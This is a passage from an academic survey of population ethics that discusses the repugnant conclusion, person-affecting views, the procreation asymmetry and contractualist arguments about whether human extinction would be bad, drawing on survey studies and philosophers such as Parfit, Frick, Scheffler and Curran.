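Parfit (2016) was not persuaded. He allowed that we can't adequately imagine very large numbers, but thought we can still understand the belief that *no* number of barely good lives would be better than many very good ones. People can understand it, but Huemer asks whether they have reason to believe it. If the belief comes from picturing the two worlds, a faulty picture is a reason to doubt it. Parfit could reply that it comes from thinking about the quality of the lives, which doesn't require picturing trillions of people. Huemer's argument is also a weaker defense of the very repugnant conclusion, because the torment in that world is easy to imagine.

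The economist John Quiggin rejects this kind of calculation. In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, written as John Q (2023), he argues that utilitarianism is a political philosophy about how a community should share its resources. He sees utility as a theoretical device for comparing allocations, not a quantity in people's heads that can be added up. That is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers in these examples. But Arrhenius's conditions require only rough comparisons, such as between an excellent life and a barely good one, so the puzzle remains even if utility can't be measured exactly.

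*What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 philosophers and economists, including Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. They hold that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that the field has given too much attention to avoiding it. They agreed for different reasons: some believe the conclusion, some are unsure but think accepting it would not be a serious problem, and some think the comparison makes no sense. They also argue that because government decisions affect the size of future populations, researchers shouldn't put off other work in population ethics until one puzzle is solved.

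The 29 authors' agreement suggests that showing a theory leads to the repugnant conclusion isn't enough to refute it. But their agreement isn't an argument for the total view, and they were not a representative sample of the field.

### What people who are not philosophers think

These arguments all appeal to intuitions, and until recently few people had checked how widely others share them. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in total. Most of the experiments used a welfare scale from −100 to +100 and asked people to rate their preference between populations on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference.

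People cared about both total and average happiness. In one experiment with 789 participants, they preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000 equally happy ones. But they slightly preferred a billion to ten billion, and the median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million. In another experiment, with 825 participants, people strongly preferred 4,000 people at happiness level 60 to 6,000 at level 40, although total happiness was the same. Only 47 per cent correctly said that the totals were equal.

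A third experiment, with 461 participants, set the two principles against each other. People preferred 100,000 people at level 90 to 1,000 at level 100, and were about evenly split when the larger group was at level 70. At level 50 they preferred the smaller group, even when the larger one had a billion people. Nobody was asked about an enormous population near level 0, but Caviola and colleagues expect that most people would reject it.

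In the experiment closest to Parfit's first step, 482 participants compared 1,000 people at level 100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at level 10, living so far apart that the groups would never meet. Adding the second group seems harmless to many philosophers, but participants preferred the smaller population, whether they followed their first reaction (an average answer of 2.7) or were told to reflect (3.4). When the lives were bad, participants even preferred adding 1,000 people at −90 to 1,000 at −100, which raises the average but only adds suffering. Yet when asked in general terms, they said that it is good to add happy people and bad to add unhappy ones, regardless of the effect on the average.

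These answers contradict each other, so they can't settle which theory is right. They do show that the average view appeals strongly to people, though a little less when they think harder. David Reinstein, summing up two reviews of the paper, called it a strong start that needs follow-up. One difficulty is that some participants worried about overcrowding, although the instructions ruled it out.

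### Does preventing extinction depend on the total view?

A person can reject the repugnant conclusion and still want to prevent extinction. If the choice is between no future and a long future full of good lives, she doesn't have to trade quality for quantity. Her theory of population ethics determines how great a loss extinction would be.

If the critical level is 10 and future lives have an average welfare of 60, extinction is still an immense loss on a critical-level view, since each life adds an average of 50 instead of 60. If future lives average only 8, extinction is the better outcome, even though everyone would have had a life worth living.

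The average view changes the calculation more. Suppose the hundred billion people who have lived so far averaged level 20 and future people would average 60. If a trillion more people live, the average across all history rises to about 56, and if 10^14 live, it rises to almost 60. Extinction would be a serious loss in both cases, but a future a hundred times larger adds only about four points. If future lives would be no better than past ones, extinction is bad on this view only for its effects on the people alive at the time. The astronomical numbers estimated by Bostrom and by Greaves and MacAskill would then have almost no influence on what to do.

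Huemer thinks this gets human survival wrong. If anthropologists discovered that our species was much older than they had thought, we would have no less reason to avoid a nuclear war. Most people would probably agree, and Caviola and colleagues' results don't conflict with that view. When participants chose a civilisation of a billion people over one of ten billion, both would last for millions of years, so the choice was about how many people should live at once, not how long humanity should survive.

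Their results raise a different doubt about survival. When 474 participants considered a world where some people feel as if they are falling in love and others as if they are being tortured, they thought on average that about 75 per cent must be happy for the world to be better than nothing. If the two feelings are equally intense, someone who holds the total view would require only a little over half. She would therefore think a future with 70 per cent of people in bliss and 30 per cent in agony worth saving, even though it falls short of the participants' average threshold.

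The same questions arise for less extreme disasters. Arrhenius and colleagues quote the philosopher John Broome, who thinks lost population may be a major part of what would make a climate catastrophe bad. The total, average and critical-level views can all count the absence of a very happy person as a loss, even though nobody suffers it.

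## The view that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone

Many people find it odd to count a loss that nobody suffers. If a couple decide not to have a third child, who would have been happy, no child exists to miss out. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so the couple have made nothing worse.

Jan Narveson, who opened the modern debate in 1967, later summed up the view by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. A nurse relieves a patient's pain because the patient matters, not to increase total happiness. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, objects that the total view treats people as containers for welfare, when welfare matters only because people matter.

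Governments seem to reason as Narveson does. When officials make a road safer, they count the lives they expect to save but not the children and grandchildren the survivors will have, even though the descendants' total welfare will usually be much greater. Frick takes this example from John Broome, who argued against Narveson's idea for almost fifteen years and admits that he still finds it appealing.

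Saying that existence is better for someone than never existing also raises a logical puzzle, because a person who never exists can't be better or worse off. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan answers that a life can still be good for the person living it, if the good in it outweighs the bad, without being better for her than never existing.

### Whose interests count

Person-affecting views differ over which people count. Under presentism, only people who exist at the time of the decision count. A virus that killed everyone tomorrow would be a disaster on this view, but one that killed everyone in 2200 would hardly matter, since nearly everyone alive today will be dead by then.

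Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever we choose, including some who are not born yet. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) gives the example of a bomb with a thousand-year timer, which on this view could harm people even though none of them exists yet. But in practice, almost any large decision changes who is born. Few people a thousand years from now would exist whatever we choose, so over long periods necessitarianism counts hardly any more people than presentism does.

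Actualism counts everyone who ever actually exists. This includes the bomb's victims, who will have existed, but not the generations who would have followed them, who never will because of the explosion.

On all three views, extinction is bad because of what happens to the people it kills. If everyone instead freely decided to have no more children, and the last generation lived out happy lives, none of these views would give a reason to object on behalf of the people who would have come next.

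Presentism and necessitarianism also have trouble with a simpler case. Suppose a couple know that any child they have will live for a few years in agony. The child doesn't exist yet, so on presentism her suffering is no reason against having her. She will exist only if they have her, so on necessitarianism her suffering is no reason against it either. Actualism does better, because if they have her, she will be an actual person with a terrible life.

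But actualism is also flawed, because it can imply that whatever you choose is wrong. Frick imagines a choice between creating J, who would suffer for 25 years, and K, who would suffer for 50. If you create J, K never exists, so only J's suffering counts and you should have created K instead. If you create K, the same reasoning implies that you should have created J. Yet creating J is plainly less bad, since J would suffer for half as long.

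### Depletion and conservation

The best-known problem for all these views is the non-identity problem. Parfit's main example is a society that can either deplete its natural resources or conserve them. Depletion makes life slightly better for a while and much worse for centuries afterwards. The choice also changes who is born, as a century of high emissions would. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. After a few centuries, nobody living under one policy would have existed under the other.

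| People | Welfare under Conservation | Welfare under Depletion |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at the time of the choice | 60 | 62 |
| Born in 2400 if society conserves | 70 | never exist |
| Born in 2400 if society depletes | never exist | 40 |

Depletion gives the present generation two more points. The people born in 2400 under Depletion have only 40, but their lives are worth living and they would not have existed under Conservation, so Depletion is not worse for them. Nor is it worse for the people who would have had 70 under Conservation, because those people never exist. Depletion is therefore better for some people and worse for nobody, yet most people think it would be wrong to choose it for the sake of two points.

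The American philosopher Elizabeth Harman replies that an act can harm someone without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On her account, an act harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain or disease. If Depletion leaves poison in the wells, it harms the people who fall ill in 2400, even though they would not have existed without the policy.

Harman's account keeps the idea that wrongs have victims, but it doesn't cover every case. If the people born under Depletion are healthy and merely have duller, poorer lives than others would have had, it is hard to say what bad state they are in. The account also makes every parent a cause of harm, since every child will be ill at some point. Harman can reply that the good in a child's life justifies the illness when the parents could not have given a similar life without it, whereas the society that chose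 Depletion could have given people similar lives without the harm.

Parfit thought that an act could be bad without being bad for anyone. If the same number of people will live either way, he held, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. He also thought that it makes no moral difference whether the people are the same. For example, a pregnant woman's child will be much happier if she takes a cheap treatment. Another woman will have a much happier child, though a different one, if she waits a few months to conceive. Parfit held that the two women have equally strong reasons to take the treatment and to wait. Someone could accept that both have a strong reason but add that only the first would wrong a particular child by ignoring it.

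An impersonal principle like Parfit's explains why Depletion is wrong, and it doesn't imply the total view, since it compares only outcomes in which the same number of people exist. But it is hard to combine with the view that adding a person is neutral. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child at wellbeing level 40 or a different child at level 70. If "neutral" means that having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having the first child is exactly as good as having the second. Parfit's principle implies that having the second is better. To stay neutral, a person must instead say that having a child and having none are not precisely comparable.

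A few philosophers accept that Depletion wrongs nobody. Frick quotes the philosopher David Heyd, who thinks that decisions about creating people should be based only on the interests of the people making them. This view is consistent, and Heyd could still oppose Depletion if people today care about their descendants. But it means that the couple who expect their child to live in agony have no reason, for her sake, not to have her. Most people will find that harder to accept than an impersonal principle.

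### The procreation asymmetry

Most people think the couple do have such a reason, but would have no matching reason to create a happy child for her own sake. Anyone who defends this asymmetry has to explain it. The claim that harming is worse than failing to benefit doesn't explain it, because that would weaken the reason to create happy people without removing it.

Frick's explanation starts with promises. You have a reason not to make a promise you will break, but being able to keep a promise gives you no reason to make it. For example, you have no reason to promise to meet a stranger for lunch just so that the world will contain one more kept promise. You have a reason to keep a promise only once you have made it to someone.

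He thinks that reasons to make people happy work the same way. A person's happiness matters because she matters, and she can matter only if she exists. If she exists and is unhappy, something has gone wrong for her, but if she never exists, there is nobody whose lack of happiness is a cause for concern. We therefore have a conditional reason to make sure that, if we create someone, her life goes well. The couple who have a miserable child act against this reason, but a couple who have no children don't.

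Frick also applies this to the non-identity problem. Someone who is going to make one of two promises should make the one she can keep better, and someone who is going to have one of two children should have the one whose life will go better. Likewise, a society that will have descendants either way should choose Conservation. But if the choice is between having happy descendants and having none, the happiness of those possible people is no reason to have them. Frick thinks there are other reasons to want humanity to survive.

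He published the argument again as *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), and it has drawn many replies. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticise it in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but consider it more plausible than earlier accounts. Aaron (2022) rejects the comparison with promises and similar cases, and also denies that the asymmetry follows from the idea that we should help people for their own sake. This second point seems right, because someone can agree that happiness matters only because people do and still think that creating a happy person does something good for her.

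The blog post *Good lives and un/conditional value* (2015) makes a simpler objection by comparing lives to promises. Nobody misses the promises we don't make, and promising has no point beyond not letting people down. If life were like that, a good life would be valuable only in having avoided going badly, which the post calls a bleak view.

Chappell (2016) argues in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* that nobody has a duty to have children, but that it doesn't follow that there is nothing good about creating happy people. Similarly, we have no duty to give everything we own to the poor, but their welfare still matters. Pregnancy and parenthood demand a great deal, arguably more than giving up a kidney, and people have a right to make such personal decisions, whereas refraining from having a miserable child demands very little.

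To test this, Chappell imagines a case with no such burden. A colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant realm that nobody else can ever reach, unless you pick and eat a certain apple. He thinks you clearly have a good reason to leave the apple alone. If he is right, the asymmetry is false as a basic principle, because the happiness of possible people can outweigh the pleasure of eating an apple.

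Most people also think it is better to help Ann, who exists and is badly off, than to create Ben, who would gain just as much. Chappell accepts this and suggests that Ann has priority because she is badly off, or that it is permissible to favor people who exist regardless of our choice. Neither explanation implies that Ben's happiness counts for nothing.

A defender of the asymmetry can answer that there is no reason to leave the apple alone. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* identifies his core premise as the claim that it is good in itself for very good lives to come into existence, which is what the two sides dispute. The apple example does remove the burdens of parenthood, though, so anyone who still sees no reason to leave the apple alone can't be relying on those burdens.

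| View | A reason not to create a miserable child? | A reason to create the happier of two possible children? | A reason, for possible people's sake, to prefer a happy future to a childless end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | No | No | No |
| Necessitarianism | No | No | No |
| Actualism | Yes | No | No |
| Frick | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chappell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On Chappell's view, the reason in the last column could be very strong. If possible people's happiness counted for only a thousandth as much as ours, a future of 10^14 happy people would still count for as much as 100 billion happy people who already exist.

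The asymmetry can even seem to favour extinction. Any real future would contain some misery, and if 1 per cent of 10^14 people had terrible lives, that would be a trillion terrible lives. Someone who counts this misery against creating the future, but gives no weight to the happiness of the other 99 trillion people, must conclude that it would be better for people to stop having children and let humanity end. On a softer version, happy lives can only offset miserable ones, so a mostly happy future is neither better nor worse than extinction.

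Pummer offers another solution in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. He thinks the suffering in a possible life gives us a reason that can require us not to create that life, while the happiness in it gives us a reason that can only permit us to create it. On this view, a couple may have a child whose good life will include some pain, but they don't have to. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, also denies that the asymmetry supports anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children.

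### The value of protecting people alive now

Real catastrophes would not be childless and peaceful. They would kill billions of living people, so existential risk matters even on presentism.

Lewis estimated how much. In 2018 there were 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If they all died at once, they would lose about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years of life in total. Lewis assumed a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, which is about 1 in 10,000 for a single year, and supposed that $1 billion could remove a hundredth of that year's risk. The money would then prevent

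7.6 billion × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 7,600 deaths

in expectation, at about $130,000 each. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, he arrived at an average cost of $9,200 per year of life, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. At 32.5 years each, the average comes to about $300,000 per death averted.

This is well below what American regulators will often require, since they impose costs of more than $10 million to prevent one death. But it is about 75 times the $4,000 that Greaves and MacAskill estimate it costs to save a life with bednets. Lewis concludes that reducing extinction risk is a good use of money on a person-affecting view, though probably not the best. His conclusion depends heavily on his assumptions, which he considers cautious. If the risk were ten times higher, and $1 billion still removed a hundredth of it, the cost would fall to about $30,000 per death prevented. Greaves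 and MacAskill's figures for AI safety imply about $12,500 per life saved, even counting only people alive today.

Governments could also do this calculation by starting from expected deaths. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* uses forecasts from a tournament to estimate 29 million expected deaths from extinction by 2050. About 4 per cent of the world's people are American, so about 1.2 million of those deaths would be American. If preventing each death is valued at $10 million, removing a hundredth of the risk would be worth about $120 billion to the United States alone. A presentist's figure would be a little lower, because some of the victims have not been born yet.

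Person-affecting views change which risks deserve the most attention. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* points out that Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone reverses if only the present generation counts. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill only 80 million more. Preventing such a war would therefore be far more important than building a shelter for the last survivors. Presentists, who count only people alive now, should also care most about dangers in the next few decades, because those people are dying all the time.

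### Acting without knowing which view is true

A person may find both the total view and a person-affecting view partly convincing. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, consider what she should do. She could follow the theory she finds most likely, but if even that theory has only a 10 per cent chance of being true, she might choose something she is 90 per cent sure is much worse. Greaves and Ord find it more plausible that she should treat moral uncertainty like other uncertainty and choose the option with the highest expected moral value, using her confidence in each theory as its probability.

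Suppose the present generation of seven billion can give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare to cut the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, with seven billion people in each century, there are 7 × 10^13 future lives at stake. On the total view, the gain and the cost are

gain: 7 × 10^13 ÷ 100,000 = 700 million lives

cost: 7 billion × 0.001 = 7 million lives' worth of welfare.

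On the total view, the sacrifice produces a net gain of 693 million lives. A presentist would refuse it, because each living person would give up 0.1 per cent of her welfare to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying early. But the total view puts the stakes 99 times higher than the presentist's person-affecting view, on which only about 7 million lives' worth of welfare is at stake. The sacrifice is worth making for anyone whose confidence in the total view is more than about a hundredth of her confidence in the person-affecting view.

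The ratio is far larger for settling space. Greaves and Ord imagine that people could settle 100,000 planets by giving up a tenth of their quality of life for a century. The stakes are then 100 million times as large on the total view, so almost any confidence in that view would be enough to favor settlement.

These sums assume that the two theories measure value on the same scale. That is reasonable here, because both can assign the same value to an extra year for someone alive today and differ only on who else counts. The assumption is much harder to justify for the average view. If four people at level 50 could be replaced by sixteen at level 25, the total would rise by 200 and the average would fall by 25, so someone equally confident in both views would seem to favour the change. But multiplying all the average view's numbers by a million would leave its rankings the same and reverse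 the result. Some philosophers therefore adjust the scales to give each theory equal influence. Greaves and Ord say that it is then an open question whether the total view would determine the choice in realistic cases.

The most serious objection is that the total view dominates because its stakes are so large. As the possible future population grows, even the slightest confidence in the total view becomes enough to outweigh the other theories that Greaves and Ord consider. If a person also has some confidence in critical-level views, a blend of those views and the total view dominates instead. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that nobody has a reason to create happy people could end up acting as if she believed the opposite, which makes her look rather like the victim in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging".

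Greaves and Ord reply that protecting humanity is more like insuring a house, which people sensibly do even when the chance of a fire is less than 1 per cent. They think an honest person should give the total view, or something close to it, at least a 1 per cent chance, given how badly its rivals do, and most people already think extinction would be very bad. But the same method leads to something close to the repugnant conclusion, even for someone almost certain that it is false. They admit that this case resembles the mugging, and that it is not unreasonable to reject the method because of such results.

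The stakes also grow with the size of the future under the strict asymmetry, which counts possible people's misery but not their happiness, just as they do under the total view. Suppose 60 per cent of future people would live at level 50 and 40 per cent at −50. The future would be worth 10 points per person on the total view and −20 on the strict asymmetry. Someone equally confident in both would then have reason to prefer a childless end, and the larger the future, the stronger that reason would be. If only 1 per cent were miserable, the figures would be 49 and −0.5, and the same person would have strong reason to prefer that humanity continue. So for anyone who gives the strict asymmetry some weight, whether a childless end is preferable depends on how much misery the future would contain.

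## Reasons to want humanity to continue that do not count possible lives

Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and may have most of its history ahead of it.

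Parfit named two groups who could agree with him, although counting only deaths gives the opposite answer. Utilitarians would object to losing so much possible happiness. Others care little about the sum of happiness and a lot about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which the survivors of the first war could resume. They can oppose extinction without believing that it is good to create happy people.

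Those who do not count possible lives still have to explain what extinction would destroy besides the people it kills. As Mogensen points out, billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference if humanity survives seems to be that others will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

### How people answer Parfit's question

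Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about what most people think. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the deaths in the middle outcome to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which gap was greater. The samples were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Each person saw one version of the question. The table shows the share who thought the gap between near-extinction and extinction was greater.

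| What the catastrophe does | British | American | Oxford students | Existential risk is top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 80 or 100 per cent of people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Kills 80 or 100 per cent of zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Makes 80 or 100 per cent of people sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Kills people, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Kills people, but any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

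Parfit's prediction was correct. Schubert and colleagues think people concentrate on the victims, which would explain why more of them judged the second gap to be larger when the victims were zebras or when people were sterilized rather than killed. (Among Americans, the increase in the sterilization case was not statistically significant.) People also seem to forget about the long run unless someone mentions it.

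In the utopia version of the question, participants also read that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, which the basic version left out. People in Parfit's second group could have changed their answers for that reason alone, so the utopia result may not support counting possible lives.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called human extinction bad. But when the researchers asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint. So people can think extinction is bad without being sure that extra happy people improve the world.

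Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of American participants and 70 per cent of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. But Americans in one of the surveys ranked reducing extinction risk only sixth out of eight priorities, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

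### If nobody came after us

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people alive now depend on later generations more than they realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He takes a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early in that world, but everyone knows that the last people are already alive.

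Scheffler thinks many of our activities would lose their point in either case. A scientist would have little reason to begin research on a cancer treatment that might take fifty years. He suspects that even reading novels or listening to music might seem less worthwhile. The infertility scenario is especially revealing because no one in it dies sooner than they otherwise would.

Most of us know that we will die and still find our lives worth living. In the passage printed in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler argues that the prospect of humanity soon disappearing threatens our ability to lead lives we value far more than the prospect of our own deaths does. He concludes that in this specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, though he doesn't deny that people are terrified of death.

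If he is right, we have a strong reason to want later people to exist that doesn't depend on their existence being good for them. But his evidence is a prediction about how people would feel, and others imagine the scenarios differently. The philosopher Susan Wolf suggests that people in an infertile world might turn to caring for one another and still find that worthwhile.

Even if people would despair, they might be making a mistake. In the film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe will eventually end. Viewers laugh at his reaction, although he is right about the physics. Scheffler has to explain why an end in fifty years should make our lives less valuable when an end in billions of years should not. He could point out that a cancer researcher needs people to benefit from her work but doesn't need humanity to last for ever. The philosopher Mark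 Johnston compared Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's life has value only because another will follow, the last generation's life has none, and then neither does anyone else's. Scheffler can answer that he never said later generations were the only source of value.

That answer also limits his argument. A few more centuries of people would be enough for most of our projects, so the argument gives us little reason to care whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. Handfield, a philosopher who asks how our species should end, thinks the most important reasons to prolong it are also partial and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons eventually to favour hastening the end, so our descendants could face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reason.

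### Humanity as something to preserve

Frick holds that possible people's happiness gives us no reason to create them, but he still wants humanity to survive. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake (it has "final value") and that the right response is to try to sustain it. Someone who values tigers in this way wants the species to continue but need not want as many tigers as possible. Ord's appeals to the past and to humanity's virtues also give reasons of this general kind, which do not grow stronger with each extra person.

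Frick's view supports Parfit's judgement about the three outcomes, because the first war kills nearly everyone but leaves humanity in existence, while the second destroys it. The view doesn't support the astronomical estimates, though, because a population of a hundred million on Earth could preserve humanity as well as trillions spread across the galaxy.

The view may also help with a problem that Owen Clifton raises in an abstract posted by Queen's University. He observes that losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one does not, yet the dystopia could contain more net happiness if it had enough people. Frick can say that what deserves to survive is humanity in a decent condition. But then he needs to say what that condition is and how much of humanity's value would remain if most people were miserable.

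It is also unclear what has to survive. *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick raises this question at the end of his paper without giving a positive answer. It suggests that most people don't think humanity is simply all the humans now living, and seem to treat it more like a corporate body that exists independently of its members. Uploaded minds might not continue humanity if it is a species, and a small group of survivors who had forgotten everything might not continue it if it is a culture.

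Frick objects that the total view treats people as containers for welfare, but a critic could make a similar complaint about his view. If a couple ought to have a child so that humanity doesn't die out, their reason for having her is the good of the species. Frick can reply that they may also love her for herself, but a utilitarian couple could also love their child that way.

It is even harder to say how much anyone should give up for humanity's sake. Most people would not let ten children die to save a great painting, but they might do so to save humanity. Frick's account gives no way to decide whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving humanity would justify the same sacrifice.

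### What generations owe each other

Many political philosophers start with fairness or rights. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing who they would be in it or which generation they would belong to. He thought they would agree on a principle of just savings, under which each generation saves as much as it would want earlier ones to have saved. These savings are meant to build and maintain just institutions. Once those are secure, Rawls doesn't require people to keep making their descendants richer.

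Simon Caney argues that if climate change destroys crops and spreads disease, it violates people's human rights to food, health and life, no matter when they are born. In his view, a government can't excuse this by pointing out that economic growth will make other people richer, because it may not trade rights for a higher average income.

Lukas Meyer uses a threshold to deal with the non-identity problem. On his account, we can harm people by causing them to live below a decent minimum, even if they would not otherwise have existed. The society that depletes its resources leaves later people at welfare level 40. Depletion harms them if the minimum is 50 but not if it is 30, even though a different group could have lived at 70.

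These theories give strong reasons to leave later people a decent world, but little guidance on whether there should be any later people. Rawls assumed that generations would follow one another. If nobody is born after 2150, no later person inherits too little, has their rights violated or falls below a minimum. So someone who cares only about justice may think a permanent dictatorship is a terrible wrong to its subjects but find nothing unjust in a generation that freely chooses to have no children. She needs another reason to object to that, such as Scheffler's or Frick's.

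### What each person could reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, the view that an act is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them, not because it lowers the total good in the world. They must compare their objections one at a time, as in Heikkinen's example of the headaches.

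Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applies this test to four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would stop millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it could cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. People who are never born can't reject anything, and the loss of civilisation is grounds for complaint only if somebody suffers from it.

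Scheffler's argument makes the category of trauma larger than it first appears. If the last generation would lose interest in most of what it values, each of its members has a serious complaint against whoever made humanity infertile. But nobody would have a complaint if everyone freely chose to have no children and was content with the result.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply that Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that never existing can't harm a merely possible person. Beard and Kaczmarek challenge this, but many people will find the assumption easier to accept than the idea of a victim who never exists.

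The case is different for future people who *will* exist. The philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that we can wrong people without making them worse off than they would have been. Someone who carelessly buries toxic waste fails to show proper regard for whoever will live above it, even if her carelessness also affects who is born. Kumar also thinks it can be wrong to expose someone to a risk even if no harm results. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the pedestrians he passed. If Kumar is right, contractualists seem to have a good reason to reduce long-term risks.

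Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that the reason is usually too weak. A philanthropist, Arthur, can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. Or he can fund AI safety research that cuts a country's risk of a catastrophe from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. The country has 100 million people, all of whom would die, so in expectation the research saves

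100,000,000 × 1/2,000,000 = 50 lives.

The research therefore has five times the expected value of the treatment. But without Arthur's help, each patient will die, while each citizen's risk will be only 1 in 2 million higher. If Arthur compares their complaints one at a time, he must treat the patients.

Some contractualists allow complaints to add up if they are nearly as serious as the complaint on the other side. Ten people facing paralysis, for instance, could outweigh one facing death. To test whether a tiny risk of death is serious enough, Curran imagines a man who sees a child choking across a road. A car might kill him if he crosses, but the chance is very small. It would be wrong of him not to cross, so she concludes that complaints about such a small risk can't add up to outweigh a complaint about near-certain death, however many people have them.

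Arthur might instead consider whoever would actually die, without asking who they are, but this would help only if the citizens' risks were independent of one another. He could then expect about 100 deaths without the research and 50 with it, and the 50 people he saved would have complaints as strong as the patients'. In an AI catastrophe or an asteroid impact, however, either everyone in the country dies or nobody does, so Arthur can be almost certain that his research will save no one. He must still discount each of the 100 million complaints of death by 99.99995 per cent.

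He could avoid this result by adding up the complaints before discounting them. Curran replies that he would then have to ban a flight path that saves thousands of people time if it created the slightest chance of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island. His theory would forbid taking almost any risk of death for the sake of convenience.

Curran recognises that her argument also counts against ordinary public safety measures. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she describes a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a city of ten million. An engineering project could protect the city, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the money could instead cure one dying man, Donald. Contractualism seems to favour Donald, but most people think a government should protect the city.

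She suggests judging whole programmes of protection. If a government guards against 5,000 independent disasters, each as unlikely as this one, the chance that at least one would have happened is about 92 per cent. Officials can then reasonably expect to save someone. Curran doubts that longtermists can expect the same, because each of their projects changes the probabilities so little. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption of a 0.1 per cent risk of AI catastrophe this century, even eliminating that risk would leave a 99.9 per cent chance of having saved nobody.

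She accepts that the reply only partly succeeds. A programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving lives looks worth funding, but a complaint of death discounted by 30 per cent is still weaker than Donald's. A useless project could also look justified just because a government included it in a good programme.

How far her argument reaches depends on how much the risk can fall. If a project would remove a 1 in 10 chance that everyone dies, the complaints are no longer tiny. Harry may refuse to cross a road that gives him a 1 in 10 chance of dying, so by Curran's own test these complaints can be added together. Contractualists who never add complaints would still have to save one dying patient instead, which is very hard to believe. For a donor whose money moves the risk by less than one in a billion, however, her argument keeps its force, and *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that contractualists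 should compare charities in a similar way. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets.)

One clear advantage of the argument is that it lets contractualists refuse Pascal's mugger, because nobody has much of a complaint about losing an absurdly small chance of a reward. Curran doesn't claim to have refuted longtermism. She thinks a plausible theory should let us save one person from death rather than spare many people trivial harms, and should also let us reduce catastrophic risks. She says there may be no consistent theory that does both.

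Her calculations also assume a fixed number of future people with the same kinds of complaints as ours, but extinction changes that number. If Finneron-Burns is right that people who never exist have no complaints, the contractualist case against extinction is weaker than these examples make it look.

### Whether extinction would be bad at all

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls the view that humanity should end "pro-extinctionist". On equivalence views, by contrast, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, while on further-loss views something else is lost as well. Finneron-Burns's position is close to an equivalence view, and Frick's is a further-loss view.

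The South African philosopher David Benatar is the best-known pro-extinctionist. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument depends on a difference between pleasure and pain.

| | If a person exists | If she never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Her pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
| Her pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

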